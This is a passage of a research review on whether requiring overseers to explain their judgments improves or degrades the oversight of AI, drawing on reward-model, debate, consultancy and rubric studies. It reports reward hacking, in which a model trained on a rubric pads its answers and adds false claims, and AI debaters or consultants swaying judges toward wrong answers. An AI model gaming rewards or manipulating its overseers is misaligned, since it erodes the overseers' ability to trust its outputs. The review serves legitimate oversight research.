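Similarly, in the English-language parts of the HelpSteer3 dataset, the answers people preferred were on average 9% to 19% longer than the ones they rejected. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and tested it on pairs in which one answer contained an error. When both answers were short, the model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, lists and bold text.

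Wang and colleagues then used this reward model to train a chat model. On three sets of test questions, the chat model's answers became 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before. On one set, the average length rose from 3,790 characters to 13,133. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the model added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips for composing. Under their guidelines, the annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied.

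A second reward model, trained on judgments of answers in other languages, produced no such growth. The preferred answers in that data were only 3.6% longer. This fits the idea that training amplified a preference in the labels, but a difference in the amount of training could also explain the result. The chat model trained with the English reward model went through 430 training steps, and the other only 90.

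Some of the extra length may have been useful. The wordier model improved most on all three tests, although AI judges scored them and may favour long answers. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners could benefit from the added explanations and that other readers can skip them.

Every annotator had to give reasons, so nobody can tell whether this requirement contributed to the preference for length. People can favour surface features without having to justify their choices, as LMArena's voters did with formatting. To measure any added effect of asking for reasons, a developer could train one reward model on choices made with reasons and another on choices made without them, then compare what the two models reward.

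### AI raters that reason before they judge

Developers also use AI models as raters, and often tell them to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The order matters more clearly for a model than for a person, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on what came before. The written reasons can change the verdict only if they come first, though an instruction to explain the verdict afterward might still affect it, since the model receives the instruction before it answers.

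Nvidia's experiments with HelpSteer3 provide some evidence on whether reward models do better when they reason before scoring. Wang and colleagues compared models that score immediately with ones that write an analysis first. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of how well models tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training data | Chat: score only → analysis first | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
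|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 73.6% → 73.7% | 82.7% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 75.0% | 91.4% → 90.6% |
| English parts | 75.4% → 73.6% | 84.5% → 92.7% | 69.3% → 74.7% | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| Other languages | 86.2% → 77.2% | 82.4% → 91.9% | 66.8% → 74.7% | 94.1% → 92.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6% → 69.9% | 74.1% → 91.2% | 63.7% → 73.9% | 93.8% → 92.0% |

Models that wrote an analysis did better on mathematics and code with each of the four sets of training data. On chat and safety, they did about the same or worse. This resembles the finding that explaining helps people with analytic tasks but not intuitive ones. However, the incorrect answers to the chat questions contained planted errors, some as small as one word, so those questions weren't matters of taste.

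The two kinds of reward model also started from different AI models. The ones that wrote an analysis started from a smaller model that had already been trained to reason, which could explain both their strength in mathematics and their weakness at spotting factual errors. When Wang and colleagues instead used the original, larger model, which hadn't learned to reason well, writing an analysis first gave an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 78.5% for scoring straight away.

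Averaging many analyses, like averaging many overseers, doesn't remove consistent mistakes. When the model trained on other languages wrote 32 analyses of each answer and averaged its scores, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.0% on code but fell from 77.2% to 76.3% on chat.

### Where reasoning hurts both people and models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict when reasoning would make AI models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which thinking in words impairs people. They expected models to be impaired too only where the cause was something models share with people, such as the limits of language, rather than something specific to people, such as a limited memory.

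In one task, Liu and colleagues gave a model 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and asked whether a new string followed them too. They created 4,400 of these problems. People can often judge such strings correctly without being able to say how, and some studies find that they get worse when they try to work out the rules. Guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also did worse with reasoning, by about 2 to 9 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well either way.

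The largest gap was between two models. On 440 of the problems, o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered immediately. Since the models differed in other ways, GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

Reasoning also made all six models that could process images worse at picking out a face they had just seen from five candidates, a task similar to the one in the robbery experiment. When models reasoned first, they also needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to learn categories with exceptions to the general rule.

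Reasoning helped models on two of the other three tasks and made little difference on the third. It helped them spot logical contradictions, where they otherwise did no better than chance. It made no clear difference when they had to imagine tilting glasses of water, perhaps because models have no experience of movement to draw on. It also helped them choose between options with many features described in text. People may do worse on such choices after deliberating because they can't keep all the features in mind, whereas a model can refer back to the text. Of the six tasks, this is the most like comparing two written answers, so deliberating may harm human overseers' judgments less if they can reread the answers while they think.

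These models are now two years old, but newer ones show the same mixed pattern. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations with letters. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored over 99% on two of the tasks, but it always reasons, so there is no score without reasoning to compare. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped models understand what people meant in social situations, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer to a physics question.

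The amount of reasoning also matters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that reason before answering, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The fall may occur because models write more about harder questions, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on questions about what other people believe, found that limiting how much they wrote reduced the loss of accuracy.

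The same paper reports that models given a list of possible answers often started from one of the options and looked for a way to justify it. If an AI rater did this, the rationale it wrote before its verdict would be a defence of a verdict it had already chosen. The models did better when they had to work out their own answer before matching it to the options. A developer could similarly have an AI rater write down what a good answer needs before it sees the two it has to compare, much as the annotators of the research reports made notes on each query before reading.

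## Judging AI debates and AI-assisted reviews

Overseers who compare two answers have to find their own reasons for preferring one. In a debate, two AI systems give the overseer, called the judge, reasons before the judge decides between them. If the judge then has to explain the verdict, the explanation may reflect the debaters' wording as much as the judge's own thinking.

The AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the opposing debater points it out. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, honesty is the best way to win, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful.

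### Where reasons enter

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate mainly with people in the role of the AI systems. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, wrote down any first thoughts and gave each answer a probability.
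2. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted these so that the judge knew they were genuine.
3. The judge wrote comments, such as a question or an account of how the dispute looked so far, and updated the probabilities. The debaters could see both.
4. The debaters replied in turn. The judge then commented again and either asked for another round or ended the debate.
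5. The judge's last probabilities counted as the verdict. Everyone then saw the right answer and filled in a feedback form.

Judges competed for the best average score, which was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure gets −0.15 before the length penalty if right and −3.32 if wrong, so it pays to be honest about doubts and to stop when another round is unlikely to settle them.

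The debaters give their reasons in steps 2 and 4. The judge weighs these reasons privately, apart from whatever the comments in step 3 reveal. A judge required to justify the verdict would add a written explanation in step 5, after reading hundreds of words written to persuade.

An AI-assisted review has fewer steps than a debate. An AI system produces an answer, and the same system or another one writes a critique of it. The reviewer reads both, decides whether to approve the answer, and may have to explain the decision. Unless the reviewer also sees a defence of the answer, they are given reasons only for rejecting it.

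### What explaining a verdict could change

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how an explanation might do harm. Two AI debaters argued about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One correctly argued that the government had banned them, and gave the relevant dates. The other argued that the government had only paid for research, because nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner and "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

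That sentence is a bad argument, because the aircraft did exist and a government can ban a kind of flight before any airline offers it. But it is short and memorable, so a judge who has to write down a reason for the verdict may copy it and then give it more weight than it deserves, as people seem to do with reasons that are easy to put into words. If developers trained debaters on such verdicts, the debaters would learn to write lines that judges can copy.

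A judge may also sense that a debater is dodging a question without being able to say which one. When judges only give probabilities, they can act on this feeling by lowering their confidence in that debater from 80% to 65%. If they also have to justify the number, they may go back to 80% because they have nothing to write in support of 65%.

Good wording could influence judges more generally. AISI notes that non-experts can decide whether to trust an expert based on surface features of a message, such as its tone, confidence or crispness. Asking judges to explain their decisions could add to this influence if the better-worded side is also easier to summarise.

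In an AI-assisted review, the effect of asking for a justification may depend on which decision the AI has argued for. A reviewer who is given a critique of an answer can justify rejecting the answer by repeating a point from the critique, but has to rebut the critique to justify approving the answer. Requiring a justification could therefore make reviewers reject more answers, both good and bad. If the AI had written a defence instead, the same requirement could make them approve more.

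Writing an explanation could also improve the verdict. A judge who rereads a quotation to cite it may notice that it doesn't support the debater's claim. Setting out both sides may show the judge that one debater never answered the other's main point. Judges who know before reading that they will have to explain their verdict may also be slower to settle on a first impression, like the people who predicted more accurately in Tetlock and Kim's experiment.

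In 33% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues' judges made, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. Writing that reasoning down and waiting for one more round would have let them respond, which might have prevented some of these mistakes. But this figure alone doesn't show that stopping early caused the mistakes, because judges may also stop early when they are right.

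### Debate against a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistakes after debates, while the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of those after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

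The researchers added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled. It also tested judges who lacked information rather than judges who already held a view.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. The AI model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

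Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among people with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge was still right at the end only 49% of the time. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

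Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, wrote the arguments, and each of the 92 judges read one debate of three short rounds without asking questions. Before the debate, 41.3% had the right answer, which is worse than guessing, and afterwards 57.6% did. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one, so the judges weren't just guessing again.

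Another 80 judges questioned a consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. That combination is worrying, but the results are weaker evidence for debate than they first appear. The debate group improved more partly because it started 10 points lower. The groups ended about 9 points apart, which is only 1.2 standard errors, and the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

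### When the AI is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time makes a useful test but a poor model of current AI systems, which answer most questions correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, therefore gave people an AI that was right 75% of the time and told them that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who always agreed with it would score 75%. For everyone else,

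accuracy = 0.75 × (share of right AI answers accepted) + 0.25 × (share of wrong AI answers rejected)

A judge who rejects 10% of the right answers has to catch more than 30% of the wrong ones to do better than someone who accepts every answer without checking.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. Half also read an argument that the AI had written for each option, which amounts to a one-round debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be chance, and neither group was more accurate than the AI.

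*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that on questions the AI had got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than people who didn't. Oversight needs this kind of improvement, but it hardly shows in the overall figure because the AI got only a quarter of the questions wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another study would need to confirm the result.

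The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Experts who examined the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

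Doing research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their written summaries suggest this was because many had taken a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One participant, who had accepted a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The summaries helped the researchers work out what had gone wrong, but writing them evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

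Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Misleading search results could also have raised confidence in some wrong answers without any bias. The bias explanation is made more plausible by an extra group of ten people, who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer and were right 73% of the time. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who have both should be able to do better than either, unless research and the AI go wrong on the same questions, but the freelancers didn't do better. With only ten people in the extra group, though, the true figure for research alone could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%.

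Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone. On factual questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, since harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage came from people knowing things that the AI didn't, and it would shrink as AI systems learn more.

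### How AI-written arguments move people

An AI's arguments can influence people even on everyday matters. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, with the official right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it on the grounds that many people share a bedroom.

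People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both of the arguments about it. The researchers collected 3,000 of these ratings and compared them with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table shows results averaged over the two tests.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
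| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

The arguments described circumstances that might make an answer more or less likely, but added no evidence. Every kind of argument still narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. Arguments against the right answer had the largest effect, which should concern anyone who gives reviewers an AI critique of every answer, including the good ones. Seeing both sides only partly undid the damage.

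Oddly, right answers also seemed less plausible to readers when the AI argued for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is plausible, they may infer that it is merely plausible.

People may have been just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones but avoided the ends of the scale, which would narrow the gap without changing how they ranked the answers. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the change.

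### What the judges had to write

None of these experiments on debate and assisted review isolated the effect of having to explain a verdict. The table shows what participants were asked to provide in each one.

| Experiment | What judges wrote | Did the requirement vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Comments during the session, and feedback after seeing the right answer | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | A justification with every final judgment | No |
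| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | No reasons for the verdict, only a choice and a confidence rating | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | An explanation after every final answer | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | A short summary of their reasoning on each question | Optional for the first 67 people, required for the other 39 |

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing the effect of requiring justifications, but it changed several things at once. The first 67 people could earn an extra $100 by summarising their reasoning, so many of them may have written summaries too. The other 39 had to write summaries, but they also earned $15 for each right answer and could stop researching once they felt sure. Among people who didn't get the AI's list of research questions, accuracy was 74% in both groups. This could mean that the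 requirement made no difference, or that the bonus cancelled out its effect.

Comparing separate studies doesn't show whether justification makes judgments worse either. Debate improved judges' scores by about 7 points in Rahman and colleagues' study, which required them to justify their verdicts, and by about 16 in Carro and colleagues' study, which didn't. But Carro and colleagues' judges also started much lower, judged different subjects and read arguments from a newer model.

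In its research agenda, AISI calls for experiments on how small changes to an oversight method affect its results, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question. Asking judges to write down their reasons would be an easy change to test. A researcher could randomly assign half the judges to explain their verdicts. The researcher could also polish the honest debater's wording in half the debates and the dishonest debater's wording in the rest. If explaining makes people favour the better-worded side, the polish should have a larger effect on judges who explain their verdicts than on judges who don't.

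Such an experiment would have to be large. If judges are right 70% of the time when they don't have to explain their verdicts, the researcher would need nearly 1,400 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 65%. Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate verdicts, and most of their judges contributed several.

### Time to reflect and discussion before rating

AISI also asks whether giving people more time to reflect improves training, even though slower overseers produce fewer judgments. Suppose an overseer who decides quickly is right 70% of the time. The majority of three such overseers would be right 78% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. An overseer who takes three times as long would have to be right more than 78% of the time to do better. If quick overseers tend to make the same mistakes, their majority is right less often, and the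 slower overseer could beat it with lower accuracy.

A related question is whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. According to AISI, it is best to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, presumably because more thought adds little in either case. Requiring a justification could make people spend too long on the hardest choices, since those verdicts may take the longest to explain.

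The agenda asks whether overseers would judge better if they could discuss their preferences before rating, which would involve giving reasons. It cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy. It doesn't ask whether overseers should have to write down their reasons.

Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and give a verdict, then talk in small groups in an online chat room for 3 to 10 minutes before giving a final verdict. 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one.

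Discussion can also spread mistakes. When three copies of the same AI model discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. When the three judges were different models with different assigned personalities, a judge that alone had the wrong answer was more likely to give it up than one that alone had the right answer. Human groups may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of discussions among overseers who think alike.

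Using people's confidence, which AISI also suggests, looked more promising. After reading a debate, people were right in 61% of their verdicts overall and in 75% of those they held with at least 85% confidence. But weighting votes by confidence hardly helped when the researchers combined verdicts into groups of three. A simple majority was right in 45 of 72 groups, and a confidence-weighted vote was right in 47.

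The chat-room result doesn't settle AISI's question about discussion, because everyone had recorded a verdict before they started talking and may have wanted to defend it. The AI safety researchers who discussed research proposals had also scored them first, so their result doesn't settle it either. A proper test would have some groups talk before giving verdicts and others after.

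## How the timing and form of the request change its effect

A developer who wants reasons from overseers can choose when to ask, what form the reasons should take and who should write them. Each design has different benefits and drawbacks.

| Design | What it protects | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, explain after | The judgment on the current item | Overseers may read later items with the explanation in mind |
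| Explain first, judge after | Against snap judgments | Whatever is easiest to say may decide the verdict |
| Mark evidence instead of writing prose | The link between the reason and the text | A quotation can't show that something is missing |
| Explain a random sample | Overseers' time | The developer gets fewer reasons, and overseers may not take more care |
| Have a second person write the reasons | The first overseer's usual way of judging | The developer pays two people and doesn't learn how the first one judged |
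| Allow "I can't say why", with a confidence rating | Judgments that rest on tacit expertise | Overseers may use it to save effort |

### Before or after the judgment

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a typical design in which the judgment comes before the explanation. Annotators decided whether a piece of evidence supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. They then wrote a short rationale and rated their certainty from 1 to 6.

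If the software locks the label before asking for reasons, writing them can't change that label. But the request can still affect later labels, because annotators who expect it can start collecting reasons while they read. Someone who struggled to explain why one report was unconvincing may read the next one looking for mistakes to cite. This could help, since Tetlock and Kim's participants predicted more accurately when they knew before reading that they would have to justify themselves. It could also lead annotators to focus on whatever is easy to write down.

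In experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, justifying an estimate made people less confident, so a confidence rating collected after the rationale may partly measure how hard the explanation was to write. A developer who uses confidence to decide whom to believe should ask for the rating before the reasons.

Most evidence on explaining a judgment before giving it comes from customer reviews. Companies usually ask for a star rating and then a comment. *A Moment for Reflection* proposes the opposite order, because writing gives people time to think about their experience. In four randomised experiments with 1,101 people, reviews written before the rating showed more deliberation, and the order also affected the ratings. But nobody can check a rating against a customer's true satisfaction, so a different rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

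Explaining before judging is probably riskiest when overseers work from memory, since describing the robber did the most harm when people waited 20 minutes and then wrote the description just before the line-up. A developer could collect judgments before and after the explanation, using items with known answers, to see whether explaining corrects more mistakes than it causes. This might undercount both, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

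### Marking evidence or admitting to having none

Crowd workers rated web pages much more accurately when they had to copy a supporting excerpt, but the requirement may only have discouraged cheating. *ER-Test* (2022) describes a comparison where cheating was less of a problem, because the researchers paid at least $16 an hour, chose workers with a preliminary task and removed those who submitted careless answers. Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74 when they only chose a label and 0.70 when they also marked the words that supported it. This lack of improvement is what one would expect if asking for evidence mainly keeps careless people out. Marking evidence could still have improved accuracy, which agreement doesn't measure.

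A smaller request may be enough to make people read what they are judging. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Hosseini and colleagues in which workers typed the first word of the sentence they had used to decide whether a page was relevant. The combined judgments of three workers were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% in a simpler version of the task. The longer version also had an extra test question and gave workers more information about the topic, so the typed word may not be the reason for the higher accuracy.

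Workers can't always quote a passage to support their rating. Kutlu and colleagues let them type a fixed phrase instead when the page's text didn't support the rating, for instance because the page was mostly pictures. Workers did this in about 10% of cases.

An "I can't say why" option would also let experts who sense that an answer is wrong, but can't explain it, say so without having to invent a reason or change their verdict. But people might choose it just because it is the quickest way to finish. A developer could find out who is using it honestly by mixing in items with known answers. The option is worth keeping if people are right about as often when they choose it with high confidence as when they give a reason.

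How people use an opt-out also depends on what they gain from it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges could decline to answer. Reading arguments made them slightly less accurate when declining earned them little, but had no effect when the rewards encouraged them to decline unless they were very sure. Declining to explain a judgment is different from declining to make one, but incentives would affect both. If an auditor sends back every item marked "I can't say why", overseers will stop using that label.

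### Asking for fewer reasons, or asking someone else

A developer can ask for reasons on a random sample of items and reveal which ones only after the overseer has judged them. Hoffmann and colleagues did this on 8% of trials and found no clear effect on accuracy, though they suggest that so few requests may not have motivated people to change how they judged. If so, this method would suit a developer who wants to learn what overseers look at without changing how they judge, but not one who wants them to take more care.

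A small sample can reveal common problems. If overseers misread 10% of items and their rationales show it, 50 randomly chosen rationales will include at least one example more than 99% of the time. But comparing the sampled judgments with the rest can't show whether the policy changed how people judge, because everyone expected that they might have to explain. Testing that requires a comparison group who know they won't be asked to explain.

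Another option is to ask for reasons only when overseers disagree. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had workers decide whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a particular place. When workers disagreed, some justified their answers, and others read an argument against their own answer and could change it. In an early version, almost as many people gave up right answers after reading bad arguments as gave up wrong answers after reading good ones. The researchers then selected workers whose justifications on practice questions scored high enough on a measure of writing complexity. After reading arguments from these workers, individuals were right 78% of the time, up from 58%.

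Paying for more answers can be a better use of money than having everyone justify theirs. But at equal cost, the complete procedure reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote. The task had detailed written rules, such as counting an ambassador as having lived in the country they represent, so people could make a good argument by citing a rule that others had missed. Complex writing may be a much worse sign of good judgment when overseers compare essays.

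A developer could also have one overseer judge and another person write the reasons, so that the judge would never have to put anything into words. The writer's reasons could show whether the verdict is defensible, but not how the judge reached it, because the writer, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's research, can only guess. A writer who knows the verdict will also look for ways to support it. Having the writer argue both sides would reduce this problem, but it may not help whoever reads the arguments. In a study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers who saw arguments for both answers before choosing were no more likely to be right.

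### Rubrics and overall judgments

A developer can give overseers a rubric instead of asking them for free-text reasons. Education researchers call a single overall score "holistic" and separate scores for each criterion "analytic".

Breaking a judgment into parts doesn't always make people agree more. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who scored students' answers often agreed more on the overall score than on individual criteria. A criterion can create disagreement by raising a question that someone giving only an overall score might never have to decide. In *ICLE++* (2026), annotators scoring how clear an essay's thesis was disagreed about whether a thesis that was obvious but never stated deserved a high score.

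The best level of detail may depend on what people are judging. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. The table shows how closely the physicians agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sentence-level figures vary with how the researchers combined the ratings.

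| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

Physicians can check a medical claim on its own, but they need the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Rating only three sentences gave similar results to rating six and would save much of the extra time.

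But the high agreement on correctness doesn't show that the physicians caught more mistakes. The measure corrects for chance as if people who guess used every rating equally often. If two physicians each labelled a random 97% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect, their agreement score would be about 0.91 with three possible ratings, even though they hadn't judged anything. When most sentences are correct, agreement can be high even if physicians miss the few that aren't.

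Experts may also agree more when they compare things than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged images on five qualities, and they agreed more on every quality when they compared pairs.

Developers often choose rubrics that make an AI rater's scores match people's. *ResearchQA* (2025) tested AI judges on research answers that experts had compared. The best judge agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with one another, but adding a rubric narrowed the gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added examples and background to an essay rubric. For one essay question, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria but didn't raise another model's on any. Neither result shows that the scores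 became more accurate. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* points out that agreement would fall if an AI rater were better than the people it replaced.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on answers whose intended quality was set in advance. An AI model wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, following different instructions about qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared pairs of answers or scored each answer on a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. Lawyers who compared answers picked the better one 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked the better one higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, when guessing would give 50%. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric scoring took 4.7.

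The rubrics failed mostly because they gave both answers the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. When the points differed, the better answer usually got more. The experts hadn't designed these rubrics to measure the qualities the researchers varied, so different rubrics might have done better.

Length also explains much of the lawyers' success, because the better answers tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applied to every comparison, the lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time without that part of their advantage, close to the rubric figure. But rubric scores may also have benefited from length, and a thorough legal answer may need to be long. The experiment is good evidence that these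 rubrics worked badly, but weaker evidence that overall judgments capture what rubrics miss.

Scoring the parts of something can also change its overall score. In ten experiments, consumers rated a poor experience more favourably overall if they also rated specific aspects of it, such as a restaurant's food and service. They seemed reluctant to count the same fault twice. Writing comments about those aspects didn't have this effect. A rubric could therefore make overseers more lenient without making them worse at telling good work from bad.

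### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

Developers can use both a rubric and an overall judgment. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend doing so in a fixed order. Decision-makers choose a handful of important attributes in advance, score each one separately on the evidence, and discuss the overall decision only after all the scoring is done. This should stop a first impression from influencing everything that follows. The final decision is a judgment rather than a sum of the scores, because experienced people may notice how the attributes interact.

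The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. He had interviewers score recruits separately on six attributes, such as punctuality and sense of duty, instead of giving an overall rating. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than an intuitive rating based on an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

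This is evidence about accuracy as well as agreement. But the interviews had also become more structured, so the improvement may have come partly from better questions. The evidence for business decisions is weaker. Kahneman and his co-authors describe a venture capital firm whose members believe the procedure improved several investments, but the results will take years to measure.

Overseers would fill in a rubric and then make an overall choice that need not match the scores. If the choice has to match them, as in HelpSteer3, overseers have less room to account for anything the scores missed.

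### Training AI on rubrics

What a rubric leaves out matters more when developers use it to train a model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions. Another AI model checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

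Three leading AI models then compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model could score higher by adding material. Its answers became longer and included more false claims. Someone writing a rubric has to predict errors that an overseer could usually name after finding them. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem, and their judges were AI models that could share the same blind spots.

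Mistakes in applying the rubric made things worse. When a weaker model did the checking, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found, in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, that some qualities got worse as the total rubric score rose. They used overall preferences to identify qualities missing from the rubric, and this generally produced better answers. Their result is a reason to keep collecting overall judgments even when a rubric provides the reward.

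### An experiment that isolates the requirement

To find out whether requiring reasons makes overseers worse, a developer could recruit experts and show them AI outputs from their own field. Half the outputs would be sound, and half would contain a known flaw. Some flaws should be easy to name, such as a wrong date, and others harder, such as a conclusion that slightly overstates the evidence. The developer would randomly assign each expert to one of four groups:

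- No reasons: experts accept or reject each output and move on.
- Reasons before: experts write their reasons and then decide.
- Reasons after: experts decide, the software locks the decision, and they then write their reasons.
- Filler: experts write about something unrelated for as long as the second group spends on reasons, with the output still on the screen, and then decide.
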